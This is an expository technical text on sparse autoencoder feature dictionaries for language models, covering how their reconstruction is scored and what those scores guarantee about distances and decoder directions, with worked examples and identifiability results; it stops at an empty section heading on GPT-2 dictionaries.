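# Reconstruction Tests for Feature Dictionaries Before the Study of Their Geometry

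## What a feature dictionary is and how its reconstruction is scored

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that researchers extract from a neural network to describe what the network represents. A weighted sum of a few of these directions approximates any one of the network's internal states. Researchers usually produce the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the internal states of a larger one. Since 2023 they have built SAEs for language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Some have gone on to study how the directions are arranged, including whether related concepts cluster, whether analogies form parallelograms, and whether the days of the week lie on a circle. An SAE never reproduces the internal states exactly, so these findings concern an approximation, and researchers have several scores for how close it is.

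### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model often used in this literature, an activation has 2,304 entries. Most of the dictionaries discussed below are learned from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

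The single entries of an activation are hard to interpret, because one entry tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and gives each feature a direction in the space instead of an entry of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

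$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j , \qquad m \gg n ,$$

where $x$ is an activation with $n$ entries, the $f_j$ are the feature directions, and the coefficients $a_j$ are non-negative and mostly zero. Only $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another in $n$ dimensions, so the $m$ feature directions have to overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm as long as few features are active at once.

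That picture is a hypothesis, and *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts: the network computes many features from its input, each feature is a one-dimensional direction, features combine by addition, and only a small share of them is active on any one input. The claim that each feature is one-dimensional is the least certain. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours lie along curves or surfaces in activation space. A sum of several directions can still approximate a curve, but then no single direction represents the concept.

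### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the left-hand side of the equation above and tries to recover the right-hand side. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list $z$ of strengths, one for each entry of the dictionary (each *latent*), and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

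Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero, $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and the difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the residual, which has parts of different kinds. The list $z$ is much longer than the activation. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every entry of the activation, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

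Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

in which $S$ penalises lists with many or strong active latents and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts against accuracy. (Many versions add a term that revives latents which have stopped firing altogether.) The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, recommend comparing SAEs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, since many scores move with it.

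In principal component analysis (PCA), an older method than the SAE, the first component is the direction along which a cloud of vectors varies most. Each later component is the direction of most variation among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, liken PCA to an autoencoder whose middle layer is narrower than its input, because both are fitted to explain as much variance as possible with a few dimensions shared by every input. An SAE instead has more latents than the activation has entries and uses a different handful for each input. The rationale is that a large body of text covers many concepts, while one passage contains few of them.

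The variants differ mainly in how they keep that handful small:

- The ReLU variant sets negative encoder outputs to zero and adds an L1 penalty, the sum of all the latents' strengths, to the loss.
- TopK, the variant that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 without any penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latents across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that an input can have one active latent or more than 80. After training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule.
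- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes everything below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.
- Matryoshka SAEs, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require the first few hundred or thousand latents to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger set containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B the sparsity itself comes from BatchTopK.

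The L1 penalty makes active latents somewhat weaker than accurate reconstruction requires, which has some bearing on geometry. The penalty increases with the latents' strength as well as their number, so weakening them slightly lowers the total loss. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues call this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They measure it with $\gamma$, the number by which all the reconstructions must be divided to minimize squared error, so $\gamma$ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too short. Their Gated SAE, which applies the penalty only to the choice of latents and not to their strengths, brings $\gamma$ close to 1.

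For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction. Researchers who propose a new variant therefore plot reconstruction accuracy against L0, the number of active latents, and try to show a better curve. Karvonen and colleagues regard that curve as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

### Explained variance

The most direct score compares the dictionary with a very lazy alternative, which is to answer every input with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

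$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = 1 - \mathrm{EV}.$$

Explained variance (EV) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which some papers call normalised mean squared error, is 1 minus EV. Papers don't always compute these scores the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to unit length before computing errors, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the JumpReLU evaluation, left out padding tokens and the markers at the start and end of a text.

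In a small example, the activations are $(3,0)$ for something red, $(0,3)$ for a triangle and $(3,3)$ for a red triangle. Their average is $(2,2)$, and their squared distances from it are 5, 5 and 2, for a total of 12. The dictionary has a "red" direction $(1,0)$, a "triangle" direction $(0,1)$ and no offsets. Severe shrinkage reduces each active coefficient from 3 to 2, so the reconstructions are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$. The squared errors are 1, 1 and 2, for a total of 4. Explained variance is therefore $1 - 4/12$, or about 0.67.

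These reconstructions miss a third of the variance but form the same triangle as the originals at two thirds of the size (so $\gamma$ is 2/3 as well). A second set of reconstructions might get the first two activations exactly right and turn the third into $(1,3)$. The total squared error is again 4 and the score is again 0.67, but the red triangle is now at distance 1 from the triangle and about 3.6 from the red thing, whereas the original was at distance 3 from both. Someone using the second set would wrongly conclude that the red triangle resembles the triangle more than the red thing. In the first set, the two distances are still equal.

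PCA scores higher than either. The first principal component of the three activations runs along $(1,-1)$, and reconstructing the activations from their average and this component leaves a squared error of 3, for an explained variance of 0.75. But $(1,-1)$ means something like "red minus triangle", which is neither of the concepts that went into the data.

### Scores from splicing

Explained variance weights each direction by how widely the activations spread along it. The later layers of the model may depend heavily on a direction with little spread, and an error there would barely change the score. So researchers also test the reconstruction inside the model, using a method called splicing. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on the result.

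The model's own training measure, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Writing $H_{\text{orig}}$ for the cross-entropy of the intact model and $H_{\text{splice}}$ for its value with reconstructions in place,

$$\text{splice loss} = H_{\text{splice}} - H_{\text{orig}} .$$

Papers also call this "delta LM loss" or cross-entropy degradation. Because it looks only at the token that actually followed, it can miss changes elsewhere in the prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole predicted distribution $P$ of the intact model with the distribution $Q$ of the spliced one, summing over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary and then averaging over positions in the text:

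$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

Suppose the intact model gives Paris a probability of 0.5, Lyon 0.4 and Rome 0.1, the spliced model gives Paris 0.5, Lyon 0.1 and Rome 0.4, and the next word is Paris. The splice loss at that position is zero because both models give Paris the same probability, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 (with natural logarithms) because the spliced model swaps the probabilities of Lyon and Rome.

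Raw differences in cross-entropy are hard to judge on their own, so many papers put them on a scale. If $H_0$ is the cross-entropy after setting the activation to zero,

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{splice}} - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{splice}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}} .$$

The Gated SAE paper uses the left-hand version, and SAEBench uses one that is algebraically the same as the right-hand version. If the loss is 2.5 for the intact model, 12.5 with the activation zeroed and 2.8 after splicing, the splice loss is 0.3 and loss recovered is 97%. The percentage looks good partly because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much.

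Scores from splicing and explained variance mostly rise together, but they can rank two dictionaries differently. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations with less squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels tested (16, 32 and 64 active latents). BatchTopK also had the smaller splice loss at 16, but JumpReLU had the smaller splice loss at 32 and 64.

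### Directions, reconstructions and firing patterns

Explained variance, splice loss, KL divergence and loss recovered all depend on the dictionary only through its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Two dictionaries that produce identical reconstructions therefore get identical scores even if their features differ, and geometric conclusions are often about the features.

The red triangle example shows how much two such dictionaries can differ. Dictionary A has two directions, "red" and "triangle", and its reconstructions are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$. Dictionary B gives the same reconstructions but has a third latent, "red triangle", which points along $(1,1)$ and fires alone on the third activation.

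| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions | (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) | (2,0), (0,2), (2,2) |
| Explained variance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| L0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Angles between decoder directions | 90° | 90°, 45°, 45° |
| Latents that fire together | "red" with "triangle" | none |

B is sparser and has a lower L1 penalty, so training with enough spare latents will tend towards B. Bussmann and colleagues, in the Matryoshka paper, call this outcome feature composition and count it among the known distortions of SAEs. Both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet provide no information about the model.

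A claim about *decoder directions* concerns the vectors $d_j$ themselves, as when Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms among the directions of a Gemma dictionary or measured the cosine similarity between pairs. In the example, someone studying A would report two unrelated concepts at right angles, while someone studying B would report a small fan of directions, with "red triangle" halfway between the others.

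A claim about *reconstructed activations* concerns the set of points $\hat{x}$, or the part of each point that a chosen group of latents contributes. These points are in the same space as the original activations, so one can compare the two sets directly. Of these objects, the fidelity scores directly test only the reconstructed activations.

The *pattern of which latents fire together* is measured without using their directions. Li and colleagues grouped latents by whether they were active within the same block of 256 tokens, then tested whether latents in the same group also had similar directions. This was a real test because they had not used the directions to form the groups, which would have guaranteed agreement.

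Bhalla and colleagues write that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the model's representations, but also that low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the SAE recovers a curved shape coherently. These remarks are compatible because they concern different objects. The first is about the reconstructed activations, and it holds if the error is small enough. The second is about how the shape is divided among the latents, since the same curve can be represented by one compact group of latents or by scattered fragments. They add that similarity between decoder directions may not be enough to find the latents belonging to one curve, so their own search uses firing patterns.

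### The dictionary comes first

In most of this work, researchers train a dictionary and freeze it before anyone studies its geometry. Often a different group does the geometric study, using published dictionaries. This order makes sense because an SAE can be trained without a list of concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has named. They report that simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering concepts the researcher has already named, but are much less suited to finding new ones.

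Flaws in the dictionary's training also affect its geometry. For example, training can leave a feature in the residual. That feature then has no latent and no direction, so it cannot appear in any cluster or curve drawn from the dictionary. FVU measures the total size of what is missing, but not what it consists of.

The other kind of error distorts how the reconstruction is divided among latents without affecting the reconstruction itself. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a small model of children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words: "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily" because a new latent fired on that name instead, an effect called feature absorption. A study of firing patterns in the larger dictionary would place "Lily"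 apart from the female words, though the model treats it as a female name. Latent directions can also be distorted, and careful clustering afterwards would not correct them. In artificial data with a known tree of parent and child features, they found that an ordinary SAE learned child directions that overlapped heavily with their parents' directions, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap.

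It is also unsafe to choose a dictionary by its reconstruction score alone. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than competing designs but show less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues also found this when they compared seven SAE designs.

Bhalla and colleagues worked in the opposite order. They wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as the day of the week, applied PCA to the activations themselves, and then examined how an SAE represented the resulting curve. This gives a reference shape that doesn't depend on the dictionary, but only for concepts that somebody already thought to test.

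## What a known error guarantees about distances and directions

A published dictionary usually comes with an explained variance. A few lines of arithmetic show how that figure constrains the distances between activations. The figure alone places almost no constraint on decoder directions, so any assurance about them comes from sparsity.

### Distances between reconstructed activations

If activations average to zero and their squared length averages 1, their total variance is 1, and a dictionary with an FVU of 0.15 has a mean squared error of 0.15. This FVU is realistic. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five small SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, and all five had an FVU between 0.14 and 0.15. The typical error (the root mean square, here and below) is $\sqrt{0.15}$, or about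 0.39. Two activations $x$ and $y$ drawn independently have a mean squared distance of $1 + 1 = 2$, because their inner product averages to zero, so the typical distance is about 1.41.

Write $e_x = x - \hat{x}$ for the residual of $x$. Since $\hat{x} - \hat{y} = (x - y) - (e_x - e_y)$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\bigl|\, \|\hat{x} - \hat{y}\| - \|x - y\| \,\bigr| \;\le\; \|e_x\| + \|e_y\| .$$

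Two errors of typical size add up to 0.77. A pair of activations at the typical distance of 1.41 can therefore have reconstructions anywhere from 0.64 to 2.19 apart, a change of up to 55%. The distance reaches either extreme only when both errors lie along the line joining the two points and point in opposite directions.

This can happen to some pairs but not to all. For two independent draws, the difference $e_x - e_y$ has a typical size of at most $\sqrt{0.30}$, or 0.55, so the typical distance over the whole data set can change by at most 39%. Pure shrinkage reaches that limit. If every reconstruction is 0.61 times its activation, the FVU is 0.15 and every distance is 39% too short, but all angles and ratios of distances are correct.

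The change is much smaller if the residuals are uncorrelated with the reconstructions and with each other. The squared lengths then add, so the reconstructions have a mean squared length of $1 - 0.15 = 0.85$ and a typical distance of $\sqrt{1.7}$, or 1.30, about 8% shorter than the original. The shrinkage measure $\gamma$ of Rajamanoharan and colleagues tests part of this assumption. It equals 1 when no rescaling of the reconstructions would lower the error, which is true exactly when residual and reconstruction have an average inner product of zero. But $\gamma$ is an average over all the text, so a value of 1 doesn't show that the assumption holds for a particular set of inputs, such as the seven weekdays.

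| FVU | Typical error | Largest change to a typical distance | Shrinkage if residuals are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 32% | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.39 | 55% | 8% |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 77% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 100% | 29% |

At an FVU of 0.5, two activations at the typical distance can end up with the same reconstruction.

The bound of 0.77 is an absolute amount, so it matters much more for activations that are close together, as those of related concepts usually are. Two activations 0.5 apart could have reconstructions at any distance from 0 to 1.27. Comparisons between distances are even less reliable, because the errors can lengthen one distance by 0.77 and shorten the other by as much. The reconstructions could show that Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Friday only if the two reconstructed distances differed by more than 1.55, which is more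 than the typical distance itself. An error of 0.39 can also turn an activation of length 1 by up to 23 degrees, so two activations at right angles can have reconstructions 44 degrees apart.

Averaging over many prompts removes some of this error. If the residuals for "Monday" are independent from one prompt to the next and average to zero, the mean over 100 prompts has a typical error of 0.04 instead of 0.39. If the dictionary has no latent for something that all the Monday prompts share, the same residual appears in every prompt and averaging does not reduce it.

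### The share rule

The FVU adds up the errors in all directions, while a geometric claim is usually about a few of them, such as the plane that contains a circle. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto a subspace and let $s = \mathbb{E}\|\Pi x\|^2$ be the share of the variance inside it. Projecting a vector never makes it longer, so the error inside the subspace is at most the total error, and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{subspace}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\Pi e_x\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\Pi x\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{s}.$$

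If the overall FVU is 0.15, a subspace that holds half the variance can have an FVU of up to 0.30. One that holds 15% can have an FVU of 1, which is the score for reconstructing only the average. So a reconstruction can completely miss a structure whose share of the variance is smaller than the overall FVU and still get the published score, if it reconstructs everything else well enough.

PCA is the extreme case of the rule. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, write the error of a linear autoencoder (one with no sparsity, whose best solution is PCA) as the variance outside the subspace it keeps. Suppose that five directions hold 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the variance. An autoencoder that keeps the first three reproduces them perfectly and loses the other two entirely, so its FVU is exactly 0.15. An SAE doesn't cut directions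 off so cleanly, but training it on squared error also favors using its capacity for the directions with the most variance.

The bound depends on the subspace's share of the variance in the data used to compute the FVU. Suppose that the circle of weekdays accounts for a tenth of the squared length of weekday activations, and that one token in a thousand is a weekday. If the dictionary collapsed the circle to its centre, the overall FVU would rise by 0.0001, too little to notice. A low overall FVU can also hide large errors in models like GPT-2 and Qwen, where one direction can hold most of the variance. If that direction holds 90% and the dictionary reproduces it exactly, an overall FVU of 0.05 means an FVU of 0.5 for everything else. Bhalla and colleagues remark that an SAE which reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the representations, but this holds only if the SAE reconstructs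 well inside the relevant subspace. Anyone who already knows the subspace can skip the bound and compute the FVU there directly, on prompts about the concept.

The share rule gives a worst case. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, shows with an exact construction that the overall error doesn't settle where the error goes, even between two dictionaries of equal sparsity. It has two activations, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a dictionary whose directions are also $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. One encoder makes the first activation too long and the other makes the second too long:

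$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{X}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{X}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is one activation. Both sets of reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1. Deshpande then fits linear readouts, which predict a property from the activation by regression with a penalty on large weights. A readout for the property that only the first activation has gives 0.50 on that activation when fitted to the originals, 0.69 when fitted to $\hat{X}_1$, and 0.50 when fitted to $\hat{X}_2$. For the property that only the second activation has, the readout fitted to $\hat{X}_1$ is the accurate one.

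Trained SAEs with nearly the same squared error can also differ in how well they preserve readouts. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term that penalised changes in the readouts. Its squared error was only 0.06 to 0.31% lower than its partner's, but its readouts differed from the originals by 10.6 to 11.4% less. About two thirds of randomly chosen readouts were clearly better, and about one in ten were clearly worse. GPT-2 did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse on a test of which name completes a sentence when it used these SAEs' reconstructions instead of their partners'.

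He also proves when every such readout survives unchanged: exactly when the reconstructions have the same inner products with one another as the originals, which means the same lengths, distances and angles. Rotating the whole cloud of activations meets that condition. Rotate a flat cloud by 90 degrees and its explained variance falls to $-1$, while its geometry is untouched. A low error is thus one way to get distances right, and a dictionary can in principle get them right without it. (The rest of the model, which reads activations in their original orientation, would make nothing of the rotated ones.)

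### Decoder directions under a fixed reconstruction

Dictionaries A and B in the red triangle example gave the same reconstructions from different directions. Gupte and colleagues prove that a linear autoencoder has this freedom too. Let the columns of $W$ be its $k$ decoder directions, all of unit length and at right angles to one another. Its latents are $z = W^\top x$ and its reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. Now rotate the directions among themselves with any $k \times k$ rotation matrix $Q$, so that $W' = WQ$. Then

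$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top ,$$

and every reconstruction stays as it was, with latents $z' = Q^\top z$.

In the red triangle example, without the shrinkage, the directions "red" $(1,0)$ and "triangle" $(0,1)$ reconstruct all three activations exactly. Rotating these directions by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The red thing at $(3,0)$ now has latents of 2.12 and $-2.12$, and the new directions scaled by these latents still add up to $(3,0)$. Neither new direction stands for a concept that went into the data.

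A rotation keeps the right angles between directions, but a linear autoencoder that doesn't require right angles also allows other changes. For any invertible matrix $M$, the directions $WM$ with latents $M^{-1}z$ give the same reconstructions, and $M$ can set the angles to almost anything. For example, the directions could be "red" at $(1,0)$ and "red triangle" at $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The triangle at $(0,3)$ is then three times "red triangle" minus three times "red".

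Gupte and colleagues had a practical reason for the argument. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, for five generations on text it had generated, and fine-tuned the original model's SAE on each generation. Fine-tuning mostly restored the reconstructions. Classifiers that used all the latents also recovered, but those limited to the best few did not, so the information was still there but spread over more latents. Results on Gemma-2-2B varied by layer, and Gupte and colleagues claim only that reconstruction can recover when the individual latents do not.

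One might hope to pin the directions down with firing patterns, on the assumption that latents which fire together also point the same way. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that nothing forces this, even when reconstruction is exact. They measure decoder similarity by the cosine between two directions. For activation similarity they take the average product of the two latents' strengths and normalise it, so that it is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents whose strengths are always proportional. Two small constructions are enough:

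- All activations lie along one direction $g$, with varying length $z$. One latent handles those with $z$ up to 2 and another handles the longer ones, and both use $g$ as their decoder direction. Decoder similarity is 1 and activation similarity is 0.
- All activations are multiples of $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. One latent contributes $z g_1$ and the other $z g_2$, always together. Decoder similarity is 0 and activation similarity is 1.

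The constructions depend on being able to choose any encoder. An ordinary ReLU encoder could not produce the first one exactly, because along a line a ReLU latent's strength can rise or fall but can't rise and then drop to zero.

### What sparsity adds

People who work on sparse coding, the older field that SAEs come from, can reasonably reply that requiring sparse codes removes most of this freedom. The rotated dictionary in the red triangle example needs 1.67 active latents on average where the original needs 1.33, and it needs negative strengths, which a ReLU or TopK encoder doesn't allow. The pair of latents for $g_1 + g_2$ is also wasteful, because a single latent along the diagonal would do. The pair that shares $g$ is an exception. Only one of them is ever active, so merging them wouldn't lower L0, and only a limit on the number of latents would give a reason to do it. Under the right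 conditions, requiring sparse codes leaves only the order and scale of the directions undetermined.

The easiest case is a known dictionary. If two codes, each with at most $k$ active latents, give the same activation, their difference combines at most $2k$ directions into the zero vector. This is impossible for distinct codes if any $2k$ directions in the dictionary are linearly independent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this condition using the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. Codes with at most $k$ active latents are unique if the spark exceeds $2k$. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) proves that recovery is stable under a small amount of noise for the whole range in which codes are unique.

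Nobody has a fast general method for computing the spark, so people often use the coherence $\mu$ instead, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Codes are unique and stable if they have fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active latents. This guarantee is weak for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions for Gemma-2-2B, and the Welch bound implies that some pair in any dictionary of that size has an absolute cosine of at least 0.0205. The guarantee then covers at most 24 active latents, near the bottom of the range in which researchers compare SAEs. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 reduces it to one active latent.

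An SAE has to learn its directions as well as its codes. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, cover this harder problem. In their setting a true dictionary $A$ with $m$ directions generates every data point from at most $k$ of them, and someone then fits a dictionary $B$ to the data. They call the set of directions that a data point may use its support. For a $B$ of the right size, their main theorem has these conditions:

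- For any two of the supports that the theorem uses, the directions in both together are linearly independent. This is the spark condition, limited to combinations that occur.
- Every direction belongs to the same number $r$ of these supports, and the supports that contain a given direction have only that direction in common.
- Each support has more than $(k-1)\binom{m}{k}$ data points, in general position (any $k$ of their codes are linearly independent).
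- $B$ reproduces every data point, with at most $k$ active directions, to within an error $\varepsilon$ that lies below a threshold set by $A$ and the data.

The conclusion is that, after some reordering $P$ and rescaling $D$ of the fitted directions,

$$\|A_j - (BPD)_j\| \;\le\; C_1\, \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every direction } j .$$

Every true direction has a fitted counterpart, and the mismatch between them is at most a constant $C_1$ times the error $\varepsilon$. A similar bound holds for the codes if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Anyone studying decoder angles would want this guarantee. However, $C_1$ depends on the true dictionary and the codes, and it gets large when directions that occur together are close to linearly dependent.

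Garfinkle and Hillar show by example that the threshold on $\varepsilon$ is necessary, and their example can be restated in terms of explained variance. Suppose each of 101 features appears once, alone, and each has its own direction at right angles to the rest. The fitted dictionary merges the first two features into one direction halfway between them and gets the other 99 exactly right. The data points for the two merged features each have an error of 0.71, far too large for the theorem to apply, but the FVU is only 0.01. The theorem requires a bound on the worst error over all data points, whereas the scores researchers publish for SAEs are averages.

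### Whether trained SAEs meet the conditions

Nobody has shown that SAEs learn dictionaries with uniquely recoverable codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) write in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this question is poorly understood. Several of the conditions for unique recovery look doubtful for language models.

Co-occurrence is perhaps the most obvious problem. If every token with the feature "Lily" also has the feature "female", then every support that contains "Lily" also contains "female", which violates a condition of the theorem. Bussmann and colleagues found absorption and overlapping directions among parent and child features like these.

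The guarantee also weakens as the dictionary grows. If $B$ has $\bar{m}$ directions where $A$ has $m$, the theorem guarantees only $m - (r-1)(\bar{m} - m)$ of the true ones. With 1,000 true features, 20 active at a time and each in 20 supports, a dictionary of 1,010 directions is sure to contain at least 810 of the true ones, but the theorem guarantees none for a dictionary of 1,053. Researchers choose the width of an SAE without knowing how many features the model has.

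The guarantee also requires an impractical amount of data. The smallest sample that Garfinkle and Hillar give for the general case is $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$. For the SAEs on TinyStories-1M, with $m = 64$ latents and $k = 16$ active, this is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ data points. The formula gives a sufficient number, and in simulations with small examples they needed only a small fraction of it. Similarly, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 synthetic points from 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. That is about 90 points for each possible support, while the theorem requires more than 1,120. A TopK SAE of the right size still found directions with an average cosine of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

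Song and colleagues also give a theorem for TopK SAEs. If such an SAE has exactly $k$ active latents, zero reconstruction error, and an encoder that returns the original code when applied to its own decoder's output, then the spark condition holds, and with enough data any two of these SAEs must have the same directions up to order and scale. They point out that training pushes towards all three properties, but the error of a trained SAE is never zero. Unlike Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, theirs does not cover an error of 0.15.

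Nelson and colleagues describe a further obstacle, which earlier work on SAEs had found. Dictionaries often contain a direction and its near opposite, because latents can't be negative. An exactly opposite pair has a spark of 2 and fails the spark condition for every $k$, and a nearly opposite pair leaves hardly any tolerance for error. Their modified SAEs allow negative strengths. They also replace the spark condition with one that is measurable on a trained SAE. For any two inputs, the decoder must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. They report that their trained dictionaries approximately satisfy this condition, and prove that the codes are then nearly unique.

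Even that result concerns whether two training runs agree, which retraining experiments test directly. It doesn't establish that the shared answer matches the model's features. The same paper also proves that a stable dictionary doesn't ensure stable codes, by constructing a dictionary that two encoders can use with equal accuracy but different active latents. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* likewise finds that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary don't guarantee correct latents.

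These guarantees for recovering true features all assume that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that much of the work on unique dictionaries assumes a particular data-generating process, and he instead studies what the best dictionary looks like for data that need not be sparse in this way. Curved concepts violate the assumption, and the dictionary can again be rotated without changing its error or sparsity. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and a dictionary covers it with eight directions 45 degrees apart, using the nearest one for each activation. L0 is 1 and the FVU is about 0.05. Rotating all eight directions together by any angle changes neither number, so neither accuracy nor sparsity favours one set of directions over another.

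## The loss of predictive performance in GPT-2 and GPT-4

All of these guarantees are based on squared error, which ignores how much the model relies on each direction. Splicing accounts for this reliance, but the usual way of scaling its result makes a badly damaged model look nearly intact.

### How loss recovered flatters a dictionary

Loss recovered measures the spliced model's loss on a scale from 0%, the loss with the activations zeroed, to 100%, the intact model's loss. If the loss on the same text is 2 for the intact model, 3 after splicing and 13 with the activations zeroed, then splicing raises the loss by 1 and zeroing raises it by 11, so loss recovered is $1 - 1/11$, or 91%. Cross-entropy is an average of $-\log p$, so at a loss of 2 the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. At a loss of 3 the probability is 5%, little more than a third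 of what it was, even though loss recovered is 91%.

The score is high because its baseline, the model with zeroed activations, performs so badly. The baseline's loss of 13 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 440,000 for the correct token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a lower loss, 10.8, so a dictionary that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 20%. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 7, the same splice loss of 1 would score 80%.

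Some researchers prefer to replace the activation with its average, which usually does less damage than replacing it with zeros. A member of the Gated SAE team said they had used zeros mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and that an average depends on the text used to compute it. The baseline also didn't matter for their purpose, since two SAEs on the same layer rank in the same order with either baseline. This is a fair defence of their comparison, but people also use the percentage to judge whether an SAE is good. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (early 2024) describes its dictionaries as seemingly good because they often recovered more than 80% of the loss relative to zeroing.

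### Twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 small

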